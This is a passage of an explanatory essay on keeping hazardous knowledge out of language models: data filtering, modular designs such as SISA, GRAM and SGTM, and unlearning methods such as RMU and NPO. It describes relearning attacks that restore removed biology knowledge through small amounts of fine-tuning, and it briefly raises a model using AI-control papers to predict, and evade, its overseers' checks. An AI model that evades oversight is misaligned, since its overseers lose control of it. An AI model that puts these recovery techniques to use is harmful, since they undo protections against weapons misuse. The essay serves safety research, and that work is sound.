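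The developer can also learn from how people use the model. In September 2026, Fox Business reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* on five cases in which researchers had used Claude for advanced biology that might also have helped weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards.

A developer that keeps the weights can also add protections such as identity checks or account monitoring. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers combine safeguards in this way so that one failure does less damage. This is a reason to keep control of the weights, but not to avoid filtering. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* includes filtering among five current practices, alongside monitoring and access control.

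Safeguards that are easy to change are also easy to switch off by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors talked to its models and rated their answers. A setting meant for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging, so nobody noticed. When Anthropic later searched the conversations, it found no clearly concerning misuse, but it now thought it more likely that other, similar failures existed. During those eleven months, people could have obtained much less of the material from a model that had never learned it.

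Commercial pressure can also weaken a screen. One company founder told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic said its changes made the safeguards more precise, which may be true. But a developer that is losing customers has a reason to loosen its safeguards, and it can do so overnight.

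### When control is not possible

None of this protects a model whose weights are public, since its users can run it without the classifiers. In the virology example, c then falls to zero, and waiting is better than including the papers. Anyone with a stolen copy of a model can also run it without the classifiers. O'Brien argues that developers can reasonably debate the drawbacks of filtering for closed models like Claude only because those models have other safeguards.

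Wei also limited the argument by not ruling out filtering for other threats or for subjects with little or no dual-use information. One example was research on AI control, which studies how to keep a model in check even if it tries to evade its overseers. A model trained on those papers might be able to predict which checks it would face. O'Brien has been studying how much of this material popular training sets contain, and hopes to train models without it to see whether they behave differently. Few users would miss the material, and screening their requests would offer little protection because the worry is what the model might do on its own initiative.

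## The case for training so that data can be removed later

With a filter, the developer must choose one set of knowledge for all users before training begins, and a screen works only while the developer keeps the weights private. Some researchers hope to avoid both limits by building models differently. They think data is hard to remove because ordinary training lets every document change the same weights. If each kind of data changed only its own part of the model, a developer could delete that part later, or switch it on for some users and off for others.

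Boglioni and colleagues found that a simple method could remove invented personal details when given the locations of the weights that held them, which lends this idea some support. Designs of this kind differ mainly in how strictly they keep the data apart, and strict separation can make the model worse.

### Retraining one shard

The strictest design is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues described in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). The developer divides the data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each one. The models never exchange updates, and a majority vote among them decides the answer to a question. When someone asks for an item to be deleted, the developer needs to retrain only the model whose shard contained it. This is exact unlearning, because the other models never trained on the item.

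Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 documents in ten shards, and the cost of training is proportional to the number of documents. Deleting one document means retraining on the 99,999 others in its shard, which costs a tenth as much as starting again. If the developer collects K requests and handles them together, the expected number of documents to retrain on, for N documents in S shards, is:

N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

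The term (1 − 1/S)^K is the probability that a given shard contains none of the K documents. With ten shards, the saving disappears quickly:

| Requests handled together | Shards to retrain, on average | Cost relative to full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 5 | 4.1 | 41% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 30 | 9.6 | 96% |

If the developer handles each request as it arrives, each one takes about a tenth of the computation of a full retraining, so ten requests take as much as one full retraining.

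Slicing reduces retraining a little further. The developer adds each shard's data in slices and saves the model's weights before each new slice, so retraining can start from the last copy trained without the deleted document. With ten slices per shard, the expected computation for one deletion falls from 10% to 7% of a full retraining, but the developer has to store 100 sets of weights. However many slices the developer uses, slicing can't reduce the computation by more than a third on average, because a document in an early slice affects all the training after it.

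SISA can also make the model much less accurate. Bourtoule and colleagues tested it with 20 shards of 50 slices each. On a simple task with shopping records, SISA handled eight deletions 4.63 times faster than full retraining would have, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 categories, handling 39 deletions was only 1.36 times faster. The share of photographs whose correct category was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points, because each shard's model had seen too few examples of each category. The researchers reduced this kind of loss by starting every model from one already trained on public images, but SISA can't delete anything from that starting model.

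A language model would face the same problem. If a developer split the text among ten models, each would learn from only a tenth of it, and the developer would have to run all ten for every answer. Researchers still adapt the method for smaller tasks. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, uses it to remove whole classes from image classifiers.

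Bourtoule and colleagues also considered a company that can predict which data it will have to delete. If it puts that data in a few small shards, it rarely has to retrain the others. The developer of a language model could go further and keep most of its text in one large body that it never expects to change, separating only the subjects it is worried about.

### Branching from a filtered model

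One way to do this is to train a base model on filtered data, copy it, and train the copy further on the withheld virology papers. The public uses the base model, and vetted researchers use the copy. If the papers turn out to be too dangerous, the developer deletes the copy. The base model never trained on the papers, so it doesn't need to unlearn them. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) calls this model branching. It avoids a second pretraining run, but a developer with four sensitive subjects may have to run five models, some for very few users.

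Low-rank adapters, or LoRA, reduce the computing resources this takes. The developer leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights for each subject, so one copy of the base model can serve everyone.

Branching excludes data in a way the developer can correct later, so its value depends on how well a model learns a subject introduced late. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that adding data after pretraining may be less effective than including it from the start. But the disadvantage was small when Roland and colleagues tested adapters on a model with 800 million weights. With its virology adapter on, the model predicted virology papers about as well as an ordinary model would after 95% of its training.

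This result supports waiting in the earlier virology example, where it made sense only if adding the papers late had few drawbacks. But the adapter was trained on only about 40 million tokens of virology, and Roland and colleagues warn that adapters may not match other methods when the later training is longer.

### Experts that data owners can withdraw

Many language models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain several parallel blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Developers normally train all the experts together, so every expert depends on all the data. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained the experts separately so that the owner of a dataset could withdraw it later.

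The developers first trained a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner would then take a copy, freeze it, and train one new expert beside it on private data. Because all the owners use the same frozen model as a reference, their experts can work together despite being trained separately. Each owner also trains a list of numbers that the router uses to decide which tokens suit the new expert. To withdraw a dataset, the developers delete its expert and list, without retraining the model.

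Shi and colleagues simulated seven data owners, with data such as news, computer code and Reddit posts. The average score over 31 tasks rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 for the combined model. They report an average relative gain of 41%, but these two scores imply about 24%. In a smaller trial, separately trained experts scored 47.8, compared with 51.5 for a single model trained on all the same data with twice as much computing. The single model scored 46.3 when limited to the same amount of computing as the experts, so training separately did not reduce performance much.

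Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on other tasks. No remaining expert had trained on the news articles, but complete removal is guaranteed only if the developer skips an optional step that tunes the router on public documents resembling each owner's data. The model may also keep most of its ability to write news. The public model, trained on web text with the news articles removed, already scored 76.0 for news writing, against 80.7 for the full combination. FlexOlmo is therefore better suited to a publisher that wants to withdraw its articles than to a developer that wants to remove a subject from the model.

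An owner who shares an expert also exposes a little of its training data. When Shi and colleagues gave the combined model the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents, it completed 0.7% of them almost word for word, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never trained on those documents. Anyone who keeps a copy of the expert can go on extracting such text after the owner withdraws the expert.

### Steering knowledge into weights that can be deleted

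Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, separates knowledge within a single training run by controlling which weights each text may change. Shilov and colleagues developed a version that they call selective gradient masking, or SGTM. They reserve a small part of every layer for the sensitive subject. In one experiment this was 64 of 4,096 processing units and one of 32 attention heads, the parts that carry information between tokens. The label on a text then determines how the model trains on it:

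| Label on the text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | All | Only the reserved weights |
| General | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| No label | All | All |

The rule for sensitive text sends new knowledge into the reserved weights, and the rule for general text trains the rest of the model to work without them. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The developer can also keep a copy from before that step as a second model for trusted users.

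SGTM is most useful when the labels are incomplete. Once the reserved weights have specialized in the subject, even unlabeled documents on it mostly change those weights, an effect researchers call absorption. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-weight model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish later. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. This share fell as they increased the model's size from 8 million weights to 64 million.

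They then tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights that was trained on English Wikipedia. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Judging by how well the models predicted articles, SGTM removed more biology than either filter. It preserved more of the related subjects than the stricter filter did, but less than the weaker one.

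The removal was also about as hard to reverse as filtering. In a relearning attack, the SGTM model took 350 steps to regain an ordinary model's performance on biology, the same as the strictly filtered model. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that developers apply after training, took 50 steps. SGTM needed about 5–6% more computing to reach the same performance on general text. But these models are tiny by current standards, and biology made up nearly 4% of the training text, which is probably more than the share of hazardous material in a real corpus.

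### A removable module for each subject

Roland and colleagues, who work mainly at the company AE Studio, extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, adds new parts to the model instead of reserving existing ones. Each layer of a standard language model contains a large block that processes each token separately. GRAM puts a smaller block, or module, beside it for each sensitive subject. If the layer's blocks receive the input h_in, their combined output is:

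h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here E₁ is the general block and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is a switch (1 for on, 0 for off), and m₁ is always 1. If the modules cover virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialized kind of computer code, the public might receive only the output of E₁, while a vaccine laboratory would receive that plus the virology module's output. The developer sets the switches, so there is no router. As Anthropic points out, four modules give 16 possible configurations from one training run.

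When the model trains on a batch of virology text, the general block and the virology module make the prediction together. The module's weights change every time, but the general weights change only with a set probability, 0.5 in the main experiment. When the model trains on general text, the general weights always change. A randomly chosen module also takes part with a probability of 0.2, so that the model learns to handle general text equally well with or without a module.

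The probability for virology text controls how strictly GRAM separates the subjects. When Roland and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1 in a small experiment, the model became better at general text and at the subjects it was supposed to keep, but it also retained more of the subjects they deleted. At 0.5, the general weights learn from half the virology batches, so deleting the module leaves some of those papers' influence behind. GRAM is therefore not exact unlearning. It can remove most of a model's special ability in virology, but unlike retraining a shard or deleting a branch, it can't guarantee that a particular paper has no remaining effect.

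### Measuring what deletion removes

Roland and colleagues measure a model's ability by asking how much ordinary training would have produced the same prediction error. They train an ordinary model on all the data and fit a curve to its error on each subject:

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants that they choose to fit the curve. Reversing the curve gives L⁻¹, the number of steps the ordinary model needed to reach a given error. The compute ratio is then:

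compute ratio = L⁻¹(error of the tested model) ÷ L⁻¹(final error of the ordinary model)

Suppose the ordinary model trained for 20,000 steps. If a model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did after 12,000 steps, its compute ratio on virology is 0.6. The ratio should be close to 1 for the subjects a developer keeps and as low as possible for those it removes. The ratio for a removed subject doesn't fall to zero because general text teaches grammar and common vocabulary, which also help predict virology papers.

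The first test used children's stories sorted by topic and a model with 26 million weights. Roland and colleagues made four topics removable, then tried to restore the deleted ones by fine-tuning on 128 short samples from each:

| Method | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
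| Branching with adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came close to matching filtering on every measure. Adapters removed more but left the model worse at general text, and the fine-tuning almost completely reversed unlearning. In one example, the researchers gave the models the opening of a story in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home. GRAM continued the story with a small alien when its module for alien encounters was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

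The more realistic test used a model with 800 million weights, trained on about 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of the four sensitive subjects. Each module was a tenth as wide as the general block. GRAM and adapters both nearly matched the results of filtering on general text, on the subjects they kept and on those they removed. Both also resisted a relearning attack that used about half a million tokens, though the same attack reversed most of the effect of unlearning. With the virology module on, GRAM reached a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology. GRAM did better than adapters when several subjects were switched on at once, because the adapters interfered with one another.

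The main saving comes from replacing several training runs with one. In this test, filtering required five models, one with only general knowledge and one for each sensitive subject, while GRAM used only as much computing as a single run. Ettinger and colleagues estimated a cost of $2.75 million for their 32-billion-weight model, and at that price five filtered models would cost about $13.75 million. This fivefold saving matters only to a developer that wants all five versions. For a single safe model, filtering costs no more than GRAM. If the developer wants several versions, branching with adapters saves as much as GRAM.

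### Larger models and missing labels

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and gave the larger models more training text. GRAM and adapters stayed close to filtering at every size. The compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. The researchers suggest that small models improve mostly by learning general features of language, while large ones gain more from the specialized text that filtering removes.

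Larger models also resisted relearning better, but the design of the test partly explains this. The attack always used about half a million tokens, which was about a fifth of the text on each sensitive subject for the smallest model but only about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker with more text should recover more. Roland and colleagues also ran each method only once at the two largest sizes. At 5 billion weights, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, which they attribute to a change in their training procedure.

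GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when labels were missing. In a test on a model with 400 million weights, the researchers removed the labels from half the training data. Filtering and adapters had to treat the unlabeled text as general, while GRAM switched on every module for it and let all the weights change. After deletion, GRAM's compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both alternatives, and it did only slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99. The researchers had to use much smaller modules to get this result. They think absorption explains it, as in SGTM, but have not confirmed this. For developers whose filters miss many documents, this advantage may matter more than the computing GRAM saves.

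### Moving knowledge in a finished model

Gradient routing requires a new pretraining run. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) attempts something similar with models that have already finished pretraining. Its method, REX, works on mixtures of experts. It adds eight new experts to each layer by copying those that the router chooses more often for hazardous text than for ordinary text, and weakens the originals. Training then continues under rules like SGTM's, so that hazardous text changes only the new experts and ordinary text changes only the old ones. The router also learns to send hazardous text to the new experts. Finally, the developer deletes the new experts and uses a light form of RMU to clean up what remains.

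On Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, this lowered the score on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP test, from 83.2% to 32.4%. Guessing would give 25%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, with most of the loss in biology and health. Deleting the experts without the clean-up left WMDP-Bio at 62.9%, so the clean-up accounted for more than half of the drop.

The removal lasted better when Jin and colleagues reattached the removable experts before fine-tuning the model. They did this so that the experts would absorb any returning hazardous knowledge, and deleted them again afterwards. With this method, the REX model scored 42.8% after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, while a model that had only been through RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3% after the same fine-tuning. But people who download the public model don't have those experts,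 and when the researchers fine-tuned the cleaned model without them, its score rose to 63.0%. The fine-tuning data also left out life sciences, so someone who deliberately trained the model on biology might recover more. REX may help a developer prepare a model for release, but these results are weaker evidence that it protects the model afterwards.

### Choosing the categories in advance

With GRAM or SGTM, a developer has to label sensitive text before training. If it realizes a year later that some branch of chemistry is dangerous, there is no module for that branch to delete, and the knowledge is spread through the general weights. Filtering also requires the developer to identify dangerous subjects in advance. But a module lets the developer include a subject it already suspects is dangerous and decide later who should have access to it.

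A developer could prepare for more surprises by making more modules. In the experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues went from four removable topics to twenty without making the model worse at general text, although it kept slightly more of the topics they deleted. A module for a broad subject would not help someone who wants a single address removed. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), by Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, describes a method that works at a much finer scale. According to Roland and colleagues, the method confines large numbers of individual facts to weights that a developer can delete, but the paper tests it at only one model size.

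Some dual-use subjects may not separate cleanly, no matter how well the developer labels them. Anthropic describes this as an open problem for both filtering and GRAM.

GRAM is also far from practical use. Roland and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which doesn't show whether a user could get working instructions from them. They also did not test fine-tuning a GRAM model to answer questions, which could strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and says it is not sure it ever will.

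### Keeping or publishing the module

If these methods work at full scale, the developer of a closed model gains the most. It can include the virology papers, restrict the module trained on them to vetted users, and delete that module if something goes wrong. In the earlier example, including the papers and relying on unlearning was worth 1 + 16s, where s is the share of harm that removal prevents. That calculation counted unlearning as a loss of 5. Deleting a module involves almost no loss, which raises the value to 2 + 16s. Inclusion is then better than waiting once s exceeds about 0.28, rather than 0.34.

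The developer of an open-weight model has to delete the module before publishing, because anyone with the weights can switch a disabled module back on. Once it is deleted, users receive something close to a model trained on filtered data, with the same weaknesses.

But the developer keeps the module and can publish it later if the papers prove harmless. In the example, adding the papers late subtracted 2 from their benefit of 10, so waiting was worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. If the module is ready to publish without that loss, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Publishing the module then becomes the irreversible step. Theft is also irreversible, and a thief who copies all of a closed model's weights gets its modules too, unless the developer stores them separately.

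## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

An ordinary model doesn't store particular knowledge in a separate module that its developer can delete, so most unlearning methods fine-tune the finished model. If these methods remove the knowledge, developers can include doubtful data and correct their mistakes later. But if the methods only stop the model from showing the knowledge, a little more training may undo the correction.

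### How the main methods work

Most methods minimize a loss with two parts, as Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spectral Unlearning*:

loss = forget term + α × retain term

The forget term falls as the model moves away from the forget set. The retain term is lower the better the model keeps its abilities on the retain set. The weight α sets the balance between the two. In the formulas below, π(x) is the probability the model gives to a text x, and π₀(x) is the probability it gave before unlearning.

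Early methods often used gradient ascent:

forget term = average of log π(x) over the forget set

Ordinary training minimizes −log π(x), and gradient ascent reverses the sign. If the developer also trains normally on the retain set, the method is called gradient difference. Because log π(x) has no lower limit, the algorithm can keep reducing the loss by making the text less likely, and this can ruin the rest of the model. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) measured the damage on TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers teach a model facts about 200 invented authors and then try to make it forget some of them. A model retrained without a tenth of the invented authors scored 0.59 for what it should still know, while a model put through gradient ascent without training on the retain set scored zero.

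Negative preference optimization, or NPO, adapts a method that trains models to prefer some answers to others. It treats the forget set as answers to avoid:

forget term = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (π(x)/π₀(x))^β)

This term can't fall below zero, and its effect fades as the text becomes less likely. It multiplies the gradient used in gradient ascent by 2r/(1 + r), where r is (π(x)/π₀(x))^β. At the start r is 1, so the two methods have the same gradient. If β is 0.1 and unlearning has made each of an answer's 20 tokens ten times less likely, the whole answer is 10²⁰ times less likely, r is 0.01, and the multiplier has fallen from 1 to about 0.02.

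RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, acts inside the model and ignores its final predictions:

forget term = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set

retain term = average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set

Here h(x) is the list of numbers that one chosen layer computes for the text, and h₀(x) is the list the original model computed. The developer picks a random direction u at the start, and c sets how far to push the layer's output along it. When the input is a virology paper, the layer produces nearly the same meaningless pattern each time, so the later layers receive little useful information. For other text, the retain term keeps the layer's output close to what it was.

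### The same answers from different weights

None of these terms measures whether information remains in the weights. Training can reduce them by erasing a fact, or by leaving it in the weights and preventing the model from using it to answer.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, defined removal in a way that makes this difference precise. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949 and that all the training text had said so. If unlearning removes the date, the weights it produces should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols, if Y is the correct answer and U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, then

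I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A model can give wrong answers and still fail this test. If it has learned to avoid saying 1948, anyone who notices which year it avoids can work out the date.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed how little a model's answers reveal about whether knowledge has been removed, even under ideal conditions. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, the language they wanted to remove. They trained a second model on the English alone, as the standard that perfect unlearning would match. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until the two models' predictions nearly matched. They also trained a new model, starting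 from random weights, to copy the same predictions.

Finally, they fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model regained Korean quickly, but the copy that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The two copies had given almost the same predictions beforehand, so testing their answers would not have revealed this difference. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

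This result is more worrying than the failure of any particular method. Gradient ascent and NPO are meant to bring a model's answers closer to those of a model that never saw the data. Here the researchers had that model and could copy it almost exactly, but the old knowledge was still easy to bring back.

### Testing with facts nobody could guess

Xiao and colleagues took their split relearning attack, which tests a model only on facts left out of the fine-tuning, from Deeb and Roger. For each subject, Deeb and Roger divided 785 facts into five equal parts, fine-tuned the unlearned model on four parts (628 facts) and tested it on the remaining 157 facts. They chose facts that give almost no information about one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century.

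They applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. They set each method's strength so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep. Accuracy on the forgotten facts dropped, most clearly with gradient difference and RMU. Fine-tuning then brought accuracy on the 157 untouched facts back to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same fine-tuning. This held for all three methods and all three sets of facts the model had learned in pretraining.

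The 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because each question had four options and guessing gets 25% right. If the original model scored 64%, then 88% of that would be about 56%. That is 31 points above guessing, or about four-fifths of the original model's 39-point margin.

The recovered answers could have come only from the weights or from the 628 facts used in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger tested the second possibility with invented people and random birth years. They took a model that had never trained on these people and fine-tuned it on some of the birthdays. It scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones, not far above guessing. Fine-tuning had therefore taught it almost nothing about the held-out facts, so when an unlearned model answered such questions well, the information must still have been in its weights.

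Two further experiments support this reading. In one, the researchers made RMU so strong that the model's accuracy on material it should have kept dropped to 25%, but fine-tuning still brought back most of the forgotten dates. Removal had therefore not failed because of the need to protect other knowledge. In the other, they built a model in which they knew the facts were hidden. They trained it on birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning quickly raised it to 83%.

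A low score on this test is weaker evidence than a high one, because fine-tuning on some facts might not uncover the others if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network. The test also needs facts that don't depend on one another, so it can't show whether a developer has removed a general skill such as programming.

When Deeb and Roger first taught the model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning, gradient difference and training on wrong answers did seem to remove them. Recovery was below 35%, close to the score of a model that had never trained on the birthdays. RMU still failed. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Benchmarks like TOFU also use fine-tuning to add their facts, so a method that does well on these benchmarks may do much worse on knowledge from pretraining.

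### Recovery from harmless text

In the same year, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, asked whether unlearning is any deeper than training a model to refuse. They used versions of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, and measured its knowledge with WMDP-Bio. They fine-tuned each version on ten examples from the retain set, which contains none of the hazardous material:

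| Protection | WMDP-Bio score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning on ten harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | not tested |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% |

Ten harmless texts can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions about dangerous biology. After training on 1,000 such texts, all three protected versions of the model fully recovered their ability to answer these questions. RMU, then a leading unlearning method, was easier to undo than refusal training.

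In another test, the researchers changed no weights but cancelled part of the disturbance that RMU creates inside the model while it runs. The score rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original, so everything the benchmark measures was still in the weights.

Łucki and colleagues had full access to the models, while RMU's designers had claimed protection only against people who send queries. The designers had also reported that fine-tuning on the whole forget set could undo the method. But surprisingly little fine-tuning was enough, and it didn't have to involve the forgotten subject. Someone who downloads an unlearned model and adapts it for an innocent purpose could accidentally restore the knowledge.

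### Why the knowledge comes back

In May 2026 Xiao and colleagues offered an explanation based on the lists of numbers that a model's layers compute for each text. These lists vary much more in some directions than in others. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation and reflect features that many texts share, while many minor directions hold details specific to particular texts. The researchers found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions. When they then fine-tuned the model on related text, it often reversed more than 90% of those changes. They estimate the share that fine-tuning reverses along a direction as:

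share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

Here σ² is the variation along that direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. When c × σ² × T reaches 3 for a dominant direction, fine-tuning has undone 95% of the change along it, but only 3% of the change along a direction with a hundredth of the variation. The formula is an approximation because it treats the network as roughly linear.

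Their method, minor component unlearning or MCU, subtracts the dominant directions before computing the forget term, so that training has to work on the others. They combined it with CIR, a 2025 method by Sondej and Yang that removes dominant directions from the gradients. As a starting point they used RMU or MLP Breaking, which makes the output of certain blocks in each layer as unrelated as possible to what it was before. With the split test on WMDP-Bio and a model of 8 billion weights, they got these results:

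| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | WMDP-Bio after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 64.0% | not tested |
| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 60.3% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

With the full combination, the model still scored close to chance after the kind of attack that had defeated every method Deeb and Roger tried on pretrained knowledge, and it lost almost no general knowledge. Most of the improvement came from CIR, because MCU alone barely helped. The model recovered slightly more on computer security questions, where its score after unlearning with the same combination rose from 25.9% to 31.6% with relearning, compared with 57.6% for the original model.

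This advance weakens any claim that unlearning can only hide pretrained knowledge, but the method is sensitive to its settings. On WMDP-Bio, the score after relearning rose to 35.4% when the researchers stopped treating the average direction separately, and to 36.7% when they removed only two dominant directions instead of eight.

The attack was also small, although the models, with 8 or 9 billion weights, were about as large as the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers fine-tuned them on a limited set of benchmark facts, while Jin and colleagues used 250 million tokens to test REX. Xiao and colleagues' formula implies that longer fine-tuning reverses more of the change in every direction, although they argue that an attacker could not reliably rebuild the minor directions. They did not test jailbreaks, or whether storing the weights at lower precision to save memory brings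 the knowledge back.

### Better unlearning on other measures

Other methods from 2026 do less damage to the rest of the model, but the evidence that they remove pretrained knowledge is weaker. BLADE, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues presented in August, sets a limit on forgetting:

forget term = average of max(0, τ × log V − H)

V is the number of tokens the model can choose from, and H is the entropy of its prediction, a measure of uncertainty that reaches its maximum, log V, when every token is equally likely. With τ at 0.7, the algorithm stops changing a prediction once its entropy reaches 70% of that maximum. Before each step of forgetting, it also trains on the retain set to repair earlier damage. This kept BLADE working through four successive rounds of unlearning on news articles, whereas its strongest competitor collapsed after two.

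On TOFU, BLADE kept as much of the other knowledge as retraining did. But it gave the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.009, while the retrained model, which had never seen them, gave them 0.116. A model without the facts will sometimes guess part of an answer correctly, so a probability far below the retrained model's suggests that BLADE is suppressing the answers.

The design also leaves the original knowledge in place. BLADE changes only LoRA adapters, so a developer can restore the old model by switching them off. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count this as a benefit because it makes mistakes easy to undo. They acknowledge that someone with the weights can bring the knowledge back by fine-tuning on the forgotten data.

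In November, Choi and colleagues kept the usual losses but changed how the training algorithm uses the gradient. Standard algorithms adjust each weight separately, but a model's weights form large matrices whose entries work together. If the gradient for one matrix is G = UΣVᵀ, where Σ gives the gradient's strength in each direction, their spectral update uses only UVᵀ, so the change is as large in weak directions as in strong ones. Xiao and colleagues had a similar aim but worked with the directions of a model's internal responses.

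Choi and colleagues made a model unlearn a tenth of the TOFU data, then fine-tuned it on a tenth of the unlearned data. With gradient difference, NPO and RMU, models unlearned with the spectral version of the method reproduced less of the unlearned text than those unlearned with the standard version. The spectral NPO model stayed close to one that had never trained on that text. However, these facts had been taught by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that tests can be too optimistic in that case.

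The spectral update reduced the side effects of unlearning pretrained knowledge but did not eliminate them. Spectral gradient difference lowered Zephyr's WMDP-Bio score from 63.9% to 27.9%, but it also lowered the MMLU score from 58.8% to 50.8%. Standard gradient difference lowered MMLU to 45.3%. In a test on real famous people, spectral RMU cut the model's score on the targets from 69% to 9%, but the score on closely related facts it was supposed to keep also fell, from 82% to 59%.

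### Reapplying unlearning after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning undoes unlearning, a developer that still controls the weights can unlearn again. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, found a cheap way to do this. Their method, K-FADE, moves the weights in a few large steps:

new weights = old weights + η × G⁻¹ × g

Here g is the direction that most increases the model's error on the forget set, and η is the step size. G is a matrix that estimates how much each change to the weights would alter predictions on the retain set. Multiplying by its inverse favors changes that barely affect those predictions. Calculating G exactly for a large model is impossible in practice, so the method uses an approximation.

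Eight such steps lowered Zephyr's WMDP-Bio score from 64.3% to 30.1%, while MMLU fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. K-FADE also changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions about 40% less than RMU did. But 200 steps of fine-tuning restored nearly all the biology performance. None of the methods McKinney and colleagues tested was robust to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid RMU and another method, ELM. K-FADE withstood Wikipedia text better, but fine-tuning on harmless biology papers undid it too.

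The developer can save the difference between the weights before and after unlearning, and add it to any later version of the model:

protected weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

This takes one addition per weight and no further training. It lowered the biology score again even when the fine-tuning data came from the forget set itself, and it worked better with K-FADE's changes than with the other methods' changes. It did not always restore the full effect, so a developer would need to test each new version.

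Many companies that keep their weights private let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, and the companies also keep fine-tuning their models themselves. Either kind of training could accidentally bring back unlearned knowledge. Reapplying the saved change addresses both cases if the company does it before anyone uses the new version. It doesn't help with an open-weight model, because someone who fine-tunes a downloaded copy to recover the knowledge won't reapply the change.

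### Distillation as partial retraining

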